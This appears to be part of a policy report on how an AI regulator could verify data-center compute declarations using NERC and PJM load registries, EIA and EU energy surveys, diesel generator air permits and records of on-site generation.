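*NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026) gives the figures behind the new threshold. US data center load was 41,827 MW, and NERC expected another 37,675 MW by the end of 2027. A threshold of 50 MW and 100 kV would cover 86% of the combined total, compared with 80% at 75 MW, the level in Texas law. Nearly half of that total was not yet in service, and new sites tend to be larger than old ones, so the register would probably cover less than 86% of today's load.

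The estimate also shows how little official data exists. NERC had no list of its own to count from, so it used utilities' answers to its alerts and a dataset from Aterio, a commercial data provider.

The April threshold was better for an AI registry. An exempt site just under 50 MW, if filled with Nvidia Rubin GPUs, could match the compute Colossus 1 had in September 2024, when it was the largest known AI data center.

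The standards passed NERC's final industry ballot in October with the 50 MW and 100 kV thresholds unchanged (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Brinckman expected FERC to approve it in the first quarter of 2027, and no data center has to register until then.

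Grid bodies have settled on similar sizes but different definitions:

| Rule or proposal | Minimum size | Which customers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC, April 2026 | 20 MW connected load at 60 kV | Any with at least 1 MW of computing | Replaced in August |
| NERC, August 2026 | 50 MW connected load at 100 kV | Sites mainly used for computing | Before FERC |
| MISO | Above 50 MW, including at least 25 MW of IT demand | Sites with that much computing | Proposed |
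| PJM registry | 50 MW peak load | All | FERC rejected most of the wider plan |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Above 75 MW | All | In force |

MISO operates the grid in much of the central United States. Howland (2026), in *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*, explains that the separate category lets MISO apply some requirements only to data centers. MISO's is the most useful of these definitions for estimating compute because applying it requires someone to determine the site's IT power. A site with 25 MW of IT power could hold GB200s equivalent to about 30,000 H100s.

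### The data a registered operator would supply

Registration alone would give NERC little more than a company, a site and confirmation that the site meets the threshold. The technical data would come through three new standards. Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, summarizes the August drafts:

| Information | Draft standard | What it adds to an estimate of compute |
|---|---|---|
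| Amount or percentage of IT infrastructure | CLO-001 | Helps separate IT power from cooling |
| Expected uses or behavior of that infrastructure | CLO-001 | Could identify AI training |
| Settings for disconnecting, staying connected and recovering | CLO-001 | Almost nothing |
| Operating data that the grid operator specifies | CLO-002 | Could include current demand |
| Recordings of disturbances at the main transformer | CLO-003 | Total draw from the grid and how fast it changes |

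The first two rows cover roughly the same information that ERCOT's form already collects in Texas, and would extend its collection to the rest of the country. An official could again use the percentage to estimate IT power, but would need to know whether the percentage refers to annual energy, peak load or installed equipment. The draft leaves such details to each region's grid planners, so some could ask for megawatts and others for a percentage.

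"Expected uses" has the same weakness. An owner might answer "AI training", which would be useful, or "cloud services", which could cover almost anything. Grid planners ask because a load's use affects how it behaves during a disturbance. They don't need to know whether a cluster is training a frontier model or generating video if the demand pattern is the same.

Owners would have to update the data at least every 13 months, after commissioning, and after any "qualified change". Each region's planning body would define that term, and some might not count a switch from H100s to Rubins, since it barely changes a site's demand. The planner might then not learn of the new equipment for over a year, and even then the draft's minimum data wouldn't include the chip model.

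These files would go to each area's planners and grid operators, so an AI regulator couldn't get them all from NERC's register. It would have to ask each planner, and the planners would need permission to answer.

Owners would have good reason to take the questions seriously, since Wilson and colleagues put the maximum civil penalty at $1,584,648 per violation per day, or about $578 million for a year-long violation. Owners also can't easily hide a site by failing to register, because the utility that serves it is already on NERC's register. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), registration includes identifying the companies that affect reliability and notifying those that must comply. A false answer about expected use would be harder to catch than a missing site.

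### PJM's registry

PJM wants a registry because it is short of power plants. Its demand is forecast to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of that, according to the American Public Power Association. PJM wanted new large customers to arrange new generation equal to their peak demand. Those that didn't would have their power cut first during a shortage, so PJM needed to know who they were.

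In its August filing, PJM (2026) uses much the same 50 MW single-site definition that FERC suggested in June, but also counts affiliated facilities within a one-mile radius as one load. A company therefore couldn't avoid the registry by splitting a campus into neighboring sites, but it could by building the sites several miles apart, even if a fast network let them train one model together.

PJM's threshold is based on peak load, while NERC's is based on connected load, which engineers normally take to mean the combined rating of the equipment at the site. If NERC uses the term that way, a half-filled data center with 60 MW of equipment connected and a peak of 40 MW would be on NERC's register but not PJM's.

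The customer's electricity supplier would submit the data to PJM, and the local utility would add anything it believed would make the registry more accurate, including tariff and contract obligations. The customer wouldn't file anything. This helps a cross-check because the figures come from companies that bill the customer and have to buy power for it. It also means PJM would learn little about the customer's equipment.

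PJM proposed to share the registry with state commissions, utilities, its market monitor and FERC, subject to confidentiality rules, and to publish only totals. In a July poll, 82% of the 66 stakeholders who responded agreed that registration was necessary to make data centers pay for the new capacity they require. That question was about who should pay, so the result doesn't show that respondents would accept using the registry to monitor AI.

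*FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that on October 9 FERC rejected most of the plan, including the "bring your own new capacity" rules and the interim service, under which PJM would have ordered the cuts. FERC found that the plan for cutting large customers' power intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory. PJM had some warning of the jurisdictional objection. In June, PJM (2026) acknowledged that stakeholders had questioned its authority, and presented a registry as a replacement for cuts that it would order itself. Its August filing included both the registry and the PJM-ordered cuts.

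FERC rejected most of the plan but may not have rejected the registry, so relying on it requires checking the order for FERC's decision on that part. The objection about state jurisdiction applies less strongly to a registry, which collects information from PJM's own members and doesn't decide whose power to cut. But the interim service was the registry's most immediate use. Without that service, PJM would still have reasons to keep a registry, such as better load forecasts and transmission planning. The August filing suggested that the registry could also support NERC's registration work.

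### What an AI regulator would gain

The main benefit of NERC's register would be a list of sites that doesn't depend on operators declaring them to an AI regulator. If the register included an undeclared 90 MW data center, an official could ask the owner why it hadn't been declared. NERC's criteria also have no exemption for older connections, so they would cover a converted cryptocurrency mine of the kind that Senate Bill 6 misses. They would still not cover a site that runs entirely on its own turbines and has no link to the grid.

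Registration would be weak evidence that a site has an AI cluster. NERC's definition mentions AI, but it also covers cryptocurrency mines and banks' data centers. PJM's definition covers steel mills as well as data centers, although PJM's forecast suggests that most new entries would be data centers. The AI sites in Epoch AI's database, some of which are outside the US, have a total facility power capacity of less than half of NERC's estimate of current US data center load. An official would therefore have to sort through many sites with little or no AI, but a register that starts at 50 MW should be short enough for that.

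NERC could make it much easier to sort computing loads by use with a small change to its data requirements. It could require planners to offer a fixed list of expected uses, such as AI training, running AI models, cryptocurrency mining and general cloud computing, and to ask for the megawatts for each. The answers would then be comparable across regions. The change would also help grid engineers, since these loads can respond differently to a disturbance. NERC's plan for further standards is due in March 2027, which gives an AI regulator an opportunity to request the change.

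## What do energy agencies ask data centers to report?

Energy statistics agencies survey data center operators to measure how much electricity the industry uses. The questions can cover the equipment inside a building, but the answers come from the operator, so they are not an independent check on its declaration.

The European Union has required annual reports from data centers since 2024. In the United States, EIA has so far run only voluntary trials, and it has proposed a national survey for 2027. A law signed in December 2026 will also require utilities to report how much electricity they sell to data centers.

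### The EIA pilots

EIA designed its 2026 pilots to find out which questions operators can answer. It used online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and planned in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA asked each of the 196 companies about at least one data center in its region, so a company with ten sites there could report on only one.

In its April letter to Senator Warren, EIA (2026) said it would ask each respondent only some of the questions, depending on the site's location, to reduce respondents' work. The topics included electricity use, on-site generation, servers, cooling systems, floor area and year of construction. EIA wanted the first answers by May. It planned to follow with a second set of pilots in at least three more states and expected to finish both sets by September 30.

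Voltgrid News found no published results in late November. Any results would be of limited use for checking declarations, because they would cover a small, self-selected group of sites and no site would have answered every question. They could still show whether operators know their IT power and are willing to describe their servers to a government agency.

The pilots also seem to have left out useful questions about hourly and peak electricity consumption. In a March letter published by Warren's office, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley had asked EIA to collect both, along with annual consumption. EIA's reply lists only annual consumption.

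### Form EIA-872

On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, or Form EIA-872. The first survey would run in 2027 and cover 2026. According to Voltgrid News, EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking about 8.7 hours, at a total cost to the industry of about $1.16 million. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and the form then needs approval from the White House budget office.

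The survey would cover data centers with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW, a threshold low enough that it would not exclude any large cluster.

EIA's notice doesn't list the survey questions. It describes the subject only as "energy consumption and energy-related physical and operational characteristics", which could include IT design capacity, peak demand and server types, or none of them. An operator has to know its design capacity to decide whether the survey applies, but may not have to report it.

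The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reports in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* that EIA's definition of a site would cover stand-alone buildings, clearly separated parts of buildings, and campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. Including campuses makes it harder for an operator to avoid the survey by reporting each small building separately. But if a 300 MW campus has two tenants and files a single form, the total does not show how many megawatts each tenant's cluster has.

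It isn't settled whether companies will have to answer this survey. EIA had written only that it "currently plan[s]" to develop a mandatory survey when *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (Senator Warren's office, 2026) presented the matter as decided in April. According to Voltgrid News, the November notice doesn't say whether this survey is mandatory.

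EIA can require answers, and it marks another of its forms as mandatory, citing section 13(b) of the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974. Given that power and the April letter, EIA will probably make the survey mandatory, but it has reason to be careful because it dropped an emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners in 2024 after the industry sued. An AI regulator should wait for the approved form before relying on the survey, because if it is voluntary, an operator with an undeclared cluster can choose not to reply.

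EIA would publish only totals because the law protects the confidentiality of survey answers. The AI regulator would get national statistics but no record of any particular cluster, unless another law gave it access to individual forms.

### The change to Form 861

EIA also surveys the companies that supply electricity. EIA (2025) describes ten surveys covering the production, transmission, delivery and sale of electricity. One of them, Form 861, collects each utility's annual sales, revenue and customer numbers by broad customer class. A data center's purchases are usually combined with those of shops and offices in the commercial class.

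That will change under the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a law mainly about faster permits for energy and other infrastructure. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, and Congress gave its final approval on December 1 (Blum, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, 2026). President Trump signed it two days later (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

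The law requires EIA to amend Form 861 to include sites with computing loads, according to 商傳媒, which cites the legal news site JD Supra. Edwards (2026) describes the requirement a little differently in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*. Utilities would have to report their electricity sales to data centers separately, according to a fact sheet on the Senate bill that Edwards cites.

If utilities report sales to each site, an official can compare each figure with the operator's own answer on Form EIA-872. Agreement would be real evidence, because the utility measured the electricity to bill for it. If each utility reports one total for all its data centers, the comparison works only where a utility serves a single large site. Dominion's territory has so many data centers that one invented campus would barely affect the total.

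Even site-by-site figures would leave out on-site generation, which supplied 42% of the hypothetical campus's electricity over the year.

### The EU's reporting duty

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centers with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kW, half of EIA's proposed threshold, but exempts those that exclusively serve defense or civil protection. Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 sets out what operators report. The first reports were due by September 15, 2024. Later ones are due by May 15 each year and cover the previous calendar year. Operators file through a national system or directly in a European database.

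Four of the indicators matter most for estimating compute:

- installed IT power demand
- energy used by the whole data center
- energy used by the IT equipment
- floor area, for the whole site and for the computer rooms

The two energy figures give the site's ordinary PUE. Operators also report water use, reused waste heat, renewable energy and data traffic, which are weak indicators of cluster size.

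Another indicator is server capacity, which officials can't convert into H100-equivalents. It relies on the performance test in the EU's efficiency rules for ordinary servers. That test mainly measures the performance of general-purpose processors, memory and storage, but AI clusters do most of their arithmetic on GPUs or similar chips.

The hypothetical campus would report an installed IT power demand of 200 MW if its two finished buildings were full. It would also report about 1,226,000 MWh of IT energy, an average of 140 MW. The servers would have used 70% of their installed power on average, which is believable. If the company had reported 200 MW and only 300,000 MWh, the average would be 34 MW, or 17%. The official would then have reason to ask whether the site opened late in the year, some of its halls were empty, or the company exaggerated.

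This test catches careless errors better than deliberate ones, because a company that invents the 200 MW figure can also invent a matching figure for energy use. To catch a deliberate error, the official needs the utility's records.

The database is also incomplete. The European Commission's first technical report on the scheme, published in 2025, had data from well under half of the data centers expected to report. While so many are missing, a site's absence is poor evidence that the site doesn't exist, and country totals are likely to be too low unless the Commission adds estimates for the missing sites.

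### Why annual energy says little about peak compute

Annual energy depends on peak demand, but also on the load factor, the ratio of average to peak demand:

annual energy = peak demand × load factor × 8,760 hours

*Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) gives the examples of a large cloud company's 200 MW data center with a 50% load factor and a 125 MW AI training site with an 80% load factor. Both use 876,000 MWh a year.

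If both sites were filled with GB200s and had a peak PUE of 1.2, the first would have about 202,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 126,000. An official with only the annual total couldn't tell them apart. If the official assumed the 60–80% average use that Epoch AI estimates, they would calculate a capacity of 125 to 167 MW. That range includes the training site only at its edge and excludes the larger site.

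The errors are larger for new sites. Suppose a 100 MW cluster starts on October 1 and runs at full power for the rest of the year. It uses 220,800 MWh by December 31, which averages about 25 MW over the whole year. An official who took that average as the site's size would underestimate it by three quarters. The same thing happens more gradually at a campus that fills one hall after another. AI regulators most want to know about these new and growing sites.

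Peak demand suits the compute formula better because the formula assumes chips running at full load. Peak demand doesn't depend on how many weeks the site was open, as long as the cluster ran near full power at least once. A reading from the busiest hour in November would show the cluster's full 100 MW. Peak demand can still understate the size of a cluster that never ran all its chips at once, and it needs correcting for on-site generation and cooling.

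PJM's large load registry could provide some of the data missing from the statistical surveys. 商傳媒 reports that FERC has approved requiring utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to the registry, though it rejected most of PJM's wider plan in October. PJM proposed to base the threshold on peak load, so someone has to determine a customer's peak before deciding whether it belongs in the registry.

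Annual surveys are also slow. A cluster that opened in January 2026 may first appear in an EU report in May 2027, 16 months later. At the recent pace of growth, the highest IT power at any single site would roughly triple in that time. Annual energy figures are better suited to checking older declarations or spotting a supposedly busy site that has used hardly any electricity.

### What each survey provides

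| What a compute estimate needs | EIA pilots | Form EIA-872 | EU reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power capacity | Not among the listed topics | Needed for the 1 MW threshold, but perhaps not on the form | Yes, as installed IT power demand |
| Peak demand of the site | Not among the listed topics | Not specified | No |
| Annual energy of the site | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annual energy of IT equipment | Can be estimated from PUE | Not specified | Yes |
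| Peak PUE | No, only ordinary PUE | Not specified | No, only ordinary PUE |
| On-site generation | Yes | Not specified | Renewable sources only |
| Chip models and numbers | "Server metrics", without further detail | Not specified | No |

The EU reports are the better source for now because they give IT power directly, so an official using them doesn't need peak PUE. The official should still find out whether the operator counted only the equipment already in the racks or everything the halls could hold. For a half-filled building, the second figure would be twice the first.

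Without chip models, the range of possible compute is as wide as it is with ERCOT's form. Floor area does little to narrow it, since operators can fit very different amounts of equipment into the same room.

### Proposals for more detailed reports

*Information is Power* (2026), by the AI policy advocacy group ARI, recommends that Congress have EIA require data center operators to report electricity use by IT equipment, cooling and power delivery. Operators would also report AI training separately from inference (running a trained model for users). To show how poor current data is, ARI notes that estimates of the energy used by one language model query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending on the method.

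ARI's split would show US officials how much energy IT equipment uses each year, as in Europe, and would help identify sites that mainly train models. But the same chips can train a model at night and serve customers during the day. An operator would have to combine power readings with a record of which jobs ran when to divide the electricity between the two uses, and an outsider could check only the total. Because the proposal concerns electricity consumption, the reports would also have the same weakness as other annual totals unless EIA added a question on peak demand.

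The Data Center Oversight Act, a pending House bill that Representative Eugene Vindman introduced on October 29, 2026, would instead require disclosure for individual sites. According to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026), operators would disclose who owns each site and how much energy and water it uses, and EIA would publish the information. A company that failed to report, or filed incomplete or misleading information, could be fined up to $1 million a day.

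Publication would let people outside government compare a company's energy figures with satellite images, permits and its own announcements. Edwards doesn't mention peak demand or chip models among the required disclosures. The Warner bill would cover peak demand, which makes it more useful for estimating compute.

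## What do backup generator permits reveal?

Diesel backup generators emit nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and soot, so a company generally needs a permit under the Clean Air Act and state rules to install a large group of them at a data center. It has to apply before the generators run, so the application is among the early records of a new site and often reaches air regulators before the site opens.

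In Virginia, companies apply for generator permits from the state's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ). In March 2023, DEQ received an application for a Vantage campus in Loudoun County with 40 emergency generators of 2,750 kilowatts each, two engines for restarting the site after a blackout, and eight gas turbines. DEQ issued the permit that September. According to Epoch AI, applications often include blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of planned buildings.

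The developer supplies these numbers, as it would in an energy survey, but for pollution control, so it has different reasons to misstate them. A company that wanted to hide a cluster from an AI regulator would still need a permit for its diesel engines. If it overstated the number of engines, each extra one would use up part of the site's emissions allowance. Generators also usually stand outdoors in rows beside the building, so an official can count them in a satellite image.

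### Reading one permit

In October 2024, Virginia DEQ approved 294 diesel generators for Gainesville Crossing, a five-building campus in Prince William County (Virginia DEQ, 2024). Buildings 1 to 3 can each have 65 generators rated at 2,250 kW, and Buildings 4 and 5 can each have 49 rated at 2,800 kW. The remaining generator is a 150 kW unit for the campus's property owners' association. The 294 generators total 713 MW.

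Some of these generators are spares, installed so that a hall keeps running if another generator fails to start. The permit doesn't identify the spares, so an analyst has to guess how many there are. The table assumes that one generator in five is a spare and that peak PUE is 1.4, the higher of Epoch AI's two defaults.

| Step | Building 1 | Whole campus |
|---|---|---|
| Add the ratings | 146 MW | 713 MW |
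| Subtract one generator in five | 117 MW | 571 MW |
| Divide by peak PUE to get IT power | 84 MW | 408 MW |
| IT power according to the architect | 72 MW | 304–306 MW |

The last row comes from *Corscale Gainesville Crossing Data Center Campus*, a project description by the architect, Corgan. The estimate for Building 1 is 16% too high, and it would have been 45% too high without the deduction for spares.

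The guess about spares was too low. With 72 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4, Building 1 needs about 101 MW, which 45 of its 65 generators could supply. Corgan describes eight data halls of 9 MW each, so the 65 generators would fit a layout with eight per hall and one for the rest of the building. Each hall would then need six generators and have two spares, which adds up to far more spare capacity than a reserve shared by all the halls.

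For the whole campus, the estimate is about a third too high, and spare generators may not be the only reason. If Buildings 2 and 3 are like Building 1, Corgan's total leaves only about 45 MW of IT power for each of the last two buildings, which have 137 MW of generators each. Corgan's total may predate the current plan for those buildings.

The 2024 permit covers all five buildings, whether or not they have been built. The previous permit, from November 2022, covered only the 65 generators at Building 1. When only that building was finished, using the 2024 total would have overstated the site's backup capacity almost fivefold.

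DEQ's file helps to avoid this mistake. The company must notify DEQ within 30 days of starting to install generators in each building. Once the last one is connected, the company must send the serial numbers and installation dates. It must also test a sample of the new generators at 90% or more of their rated capacity, unless DEQ approves a different range. Approval for a set of generators lapses if the company doesn't begin continuous construction within 18 months or later stops for 18 months, although DEQ can grant extensions.

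The ratings aren't binding, since the permit lists the equipment "for informational purposes only". The enforceable conditions limit fuel, emissions and running time. Each of the main generators may run for up to 500 hours a year, including 20 for scheduled maintenance and tests. DEQ issued another permit for the campus in July 2026, so the 2024 list may be out of date.

### How much of a site's load has backup

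Backup capacity at Building 1 is about 1.45 times facility power, which national figures suggest is fairly typical. The Better Data Center Project, a policy group, estimated that US data centers had 55 GW of diesel generators in 2024, up from 20 GW in 2018, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*. The same study estimated that data centers used about 200 million MWh of electricity in 2024, an average of 23 GW, according to the clean-air group Breathe Project. If data centers in general use 60–80% of their power capacity, as Epoch AI estimates for AI sites, diesel capacity was 1.4 to 1.9 times facility power.

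Estimates based on generator permits can be far too low for the biggest AI sites. Vantage is planning a campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, with 902 MW of IT power, according to Vantage Data Centers' *Port Washington (Lighthouse)*. Its air permit applications include 45 diesel generators with a combined output of only 87 MW (Wisconsin DNR's *Port Washington Data Center Proposal*). The method that came within 16% for Building 1 would give about 50 MW of IT power here, about one-eighteenth of the planned figure. Vantage could apply for more generators later, but the state's natural resources department describes the applications as covering the proposed data center, not a first stage.

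Stargate Abilene also seems to have little diesel backup for its size. Its developer, Crusoe, first got permission for 62 diesel generators, according to Floodlight's investigation of Texas permits, *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*. Latitude Media gives 2 to 4 MW as the usual generator size at large sites, so the 62 generators would supply 124 to 248 MW. Crusoe told Floodlight that the site's 360 MW gas plant would serve only as backup, although its permits allow continuous use. Even with the gas plant, backup would be at most 608 MW, less than the 824 MW of IT power that Epoch AI attributes to the site.

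| Site | Diesel backup | IT power | Facility power at peak PUE of 1.4 | Backup ÷ facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gainesville Crossing, Building 1 | 146 MW | 72 MW | 101 MW | 1.45 |
| Gainesville Crossing, all buildings | 713 MW | 305 MW | 427 MW | 1.7 |
| Stargate Abilene | 124–248 MW | 824 MW | 1,154 MW | 0.1–0.2 |
| Port Washington, as planned | 87 MW | 902 MW | 1,263 MW | 0.07 |

A training run, unlike a bank's payment system, can stop for an hour and resume from a saved copy, so an operator may decide to provide backup power only for the storage, network and cooling pumps. Microsoft chose a site in Atlanta with a very reliable grid connection and left out on-site generation and battery backup for the GPUs. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), this lowered costs and let the company open the site sooner.

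Batteries could also replace diesel generators, and they wouldn't need an air permit because they have no exhaust. Latitude Media cites estimates from June 2025 of about $1,000 per kilowatt for diesel generators and $1,300 for batteries that last four hours. For a site with 1 GW of facility power, batteries would cost $300 million more, or 1% of the roughly $30 billion that Epoch AI estimates such a site costs. An AI company could easily pay that to avoid a slow permit. But diesel generators can run for up to 96 hours on fuel stored at the site, so four-hour batteries suit only operators willing to shut down in a long outage.

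In Texas, by contrast, ERCOT's new emergency powers over large loads create pressure for more backup, and some business leaders are considering 50 to 100 hours of it on site, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Centers’ Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace*. But longer backup mostly requires more fuel, so it wouldn't necessarily increase the megawatts listed in a permit.

Installed generator capacity therefore gives a rough lower bound on a site's power, but no upper bound. If a finished site has 400 MW of diesel generators, its facility power is probably at least 200 MW, because few operators would pay for more than double what they need. A site with 40 MW of generators could be small or one of the largest in the country.

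### Counting data centers with permits

Researchers have used these permits mainly to study pollution. Sierra Club's *A Secret Coal Plant in the DC Suburbs* surveyed Virginia's air permits and found around 10,500 data center generators, averaging 2,500 kW. The Better Data Center Project counted about as many for the end of 2025, with a total capacity of 27 GW. The BayNet reported that Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality counted 5,447 generators, with a capacity of more than 13.6 GW, in Loudoun County alone. The counts agree well, but they all come from the same permits, so they could share the same errors.

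That total can't be close to what Virginia's data centers draw, because 27 GW is more than all US data centers drew on average in 2024. Part of the excess comes from spare generators and from generators for buildings that developers haven't finished or may never build.

The Sierra Club estimates that the average Virginia data center has about 20 generators, or 50 MW of backup capacity. At Building 1's ratio, that is about 34 MW of facility power, well under the thresholds for NERC's proposed register and Senate Bill 6. Officials can therefore use air permits to find medium-sized clusters that the grid rules miss, provided those clusters have generators.

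Floodlight found that at least 38 Texas data centers had received minor air permits since 2024, with more than 2,100 backup diesel generators between them, or about 55 per site. Texas doesn't require public notice for these permits, so neighbors may not hear about a site until construction starts. OPB's *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (2026) describes how a reporter used permits to study pollution from 14 Amazon data centers in Oregon, along a 30-mile stretch of the Columbia River.

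Permits can also help find unannounced sites. The energy analytics firm Cleanview used state permits, among other sources, to find planned data centers whose developers often work through obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC (Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*). Virginia makes this easy by publishing Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026), which lists the site name, county and issue date for well over a hundred permits. Other states and counties publish much less.

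The Virginia list doesn't give megawatts, so an analyst has to look them up in each permit and avoid counting generators twice. The 2024 permit for Gainesville Crossing repeats the 65 generators from the 2022 permit, so adding the two would give 859 MW when DEQ had approved 713 MW. Many of the listed sites also have nothing to do with AI clusters, such as those of Visa, Freddie Mac, a hospital group and US Customs and Border Protection.

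### How emissions limits affect the filings

Companies try to keep a site's yearly emissions below the level at which they would need a major permit, which involves environmental reviews and public comment. Floodlight found that more than half of the Texas data centers it identified had estimated nitrogen oxide emissions just below such a threshold. One Vantage site near San Antonio was permitted to emit 99.8 tons a year, just under the 100-ton threshold.

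A permit's yearly emissions limit is therefore almost useless for judging a campus's size. Gainesville Crossing has a limit of about 94 tons for 713 MW of generators. Oil & Gas Watch's *Data centers raced to beat Virginia's new clean air law* lists two other planned Virginia campuses with nearly the same emissions, up to 96 tons for 840 MW and 99 tons for 349 MW. A developer can fit more generators under the same limit by choosing cleaner ones or agreeing to run them less. If all of Gainesville Crossing's generators ran together at the permit's maximum hourly emission rates, they would reach the yearly limit in about 21 hours.

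Some developers also divide a project between permits. A year after getting minor permits for its first 62 diesel generators and 10 turbines, Stargate Abilene's developer applied for a major permit for 18 more generators and 41 more turbines. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Floodlight that this could violate the agency's policy of assessing a project as a whole. An official who found only the minor permits would have missed more than a fifth of the planned diesel generators. Searching for later applications, neighboring addresses and related companies before adding up the equipment helps avoid such undercounts.

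A change in Virginia's rules has made recent applications harder to interpret. DEQ expects data center generators to have much stronger pollution controls if their applications are filed on or after July 1, 2026, in line with a state law passed in April. Oil & Gas Watch used a public records request to obtain the 19 applications, totaling 2.8 GW, that developers filed in time for the old standard. Nearly two thirds of them came in the last two weeks of June.

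The deadline gave developers a reason to apply early for any generators they might want. The consultancy ALL4 (2026) advised in May that applications should be complete by July 1 and that DEQ would allow no changes to the generators during its review, which encouraged developers to request too many. But developers had to leave out later buildings that weren't ready. Google's application for Project Skye, filed on June 30, covers 21 generators at one building, on a campus that could eventually have four. The 2.8 GW is therefore not a reliable forecast of construction, and Google's 21 generators don't show how large its campus could become.

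The new standard may also change the ratio of backup to facility power. ALL4 notes that the standard doesn't exempt redundant generators, so every spare needs the expensive controls too. Developers could respond by sharing spares between halls, in which case ratios from older permits would underestimate the size of newer sites.

### Generator logs as a record of demand

When a building runs entirely on diesel, the combined output of its generators equals its facility power. For Buildings 4 and 5 at Gainesville Crossing, the permit requires the company to record each generator's output at least every 15 minutes, keep the records for five years and let DEQ inspect them. An official could use those logs to find out how much power the buildings drew in an hour when the utility's meter showed almost nothing.

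At the other three buildings, the company only has to log running time and fuel, which would give a rougher estimate. Routine tests don't help at any of the buildings, because an engine can pass a test without carrying the building's load.

Useful logs may become more common. The generators at Buildings 4 and 5 are the ones with catalytic controls for nitrogen oxides, and DEQ now expects these controls or an equivalent on all new data center generators. If DEQ attaches the same monitoring conditions to new permits, future sites will also keep 15-minute records.

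Operators may also run their generators more often. In 2026, the US Department of Energy authorized PJM at least six times to direct data centers to use their backup generators, according to Oil & Gas Watch. Virginia has limited the older type of generator to emergencies, but in late 2025 DEQ was considering whether to count planned utility outages as emergencies (Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators*). A planned outage would be especially useful to an AI regulator, who would know the date in advance and could ask for the readings. Virginia also lets generators with the stronger controls run outside emergencies.

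### Permits in England

In England, the Environment Agency requires an environmental permit for sites whose generators, including those used only as backup, have a combined thermal input of 50 MW or more, and it keeps a public register of permits. Thermal input is the energy in the fuel that the engines burn. A diesel generator turns roughly 40% of that into electricity, so the threshold corresponds to about 20 MW of electrical capacity, which is the figure an American permit would list. Mistaking thermal megawatts for electrical ones would overstate a site's backup capacity by a factor of about 2.5.

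## What do grid records miss when a cluster generates its own power?

Unlike diesel backup, the gas turbines, engines or fuel cells at some AI clusters run every day, and their power bypasses the utility's meter. Leaving aside batteries, which have to recharge, the balance at any moment is:

facility power = imports from the grid + on-site generation − exports to the grid

The grid meter measures only the power a site imports and exports. Operators pay for their own power plants mainly to save time, since connecting a data center to the US grid can take up to seven years, according to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*.

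### Four ways to supply a cluster

Suppose a data center's facility power is a steady 200 MW. The table shows how much of it the utility's meter would miss.

| Arrangement | On-site generation | Utility's meter | Load missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site plant as the only supply | 200 MW | No meter | 200 MW |
| On-site plant as a bridge, before the grid connection | 200 MW | No reading | 200 MW |
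| The same site after the grid takes over | 0 MW | 200 MW in | None |
| On-site plant beside the grid | 75 MW | 125 MW in | 75 MW |
| Data center at an existing power plant | 1,000 MW | 800 MW out | 200 MW |

A site with no grid connection has no electricity contract, so the utility may have no record of it. Such sites seem to be rare among the largest data centers. Epoch AI expects that a data center that starts on its own power will almost always connect to the grid eventually, so Epoch looks for a substation nearby.

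If a cluster runs on its own generators only until its grid connection opens, the meter eventually shows its correct size but not when it started running. The reading jumps from zero to 200 MW when the connection opens, so an official could mistake a cluster that has run for two years for a new one.

A plant that runs alongside the grid is harder to notice because the metered load is still plausible. If a cluster draws 125 MW of its 200 MW load from the grid, an official who took the metered figure for the whole load would estimate 89 MW of IT power instead of 143 MW, at a peak PUE of 1.4. The year's highest reading may be closer to the full load, because the meter briefly reads 200 MW if the turbines stop for repairs and the utility has agreed to supply the full load.

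IFP, a think tank, sees spare capacity at large nuclear plants as one near-term source of power for AI data centers. When a data center next to such a plant draws power from it, the plant's exports to the grid fall, for example from 1,000 to 800 MW. From the grid side, this looks the same as the plant running at reduced power. To tell the two apart, an official also needs the plant's net output, which is what it generates minus what it uses itself. In Texas, state approval of the arrangement under rule 25.205 would at least reveal that the data center exists.

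### How much capacity depends on on-site power

Data centers worldwide had only about 2 GW of on-site gas generation operating in March 2026, according to a BloombergNEF analysis reported in Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). That is a tenth of the facility power capacity in Epoch AI's database, though the two cover different sets of sites. Operators had plans for another 114 GW, with about 7.5 GW under construction. BloombergNEF used permits, news reports and company announcements, so it could have missed unpermitted, unannounced turbines.

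Estimates of future capacity vary widely. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas counted 59 data centers planning about 90 GW of their own generation. An earlier edition counted 46 data centers planning 56 GW, roughly 30% of all planned US data center capacity. Developers had announced 90% of those earlier projects in 2025. The American Public Power Association relays Cleanview's warning that some projects may be duplicates, as happens in interconnection queues.

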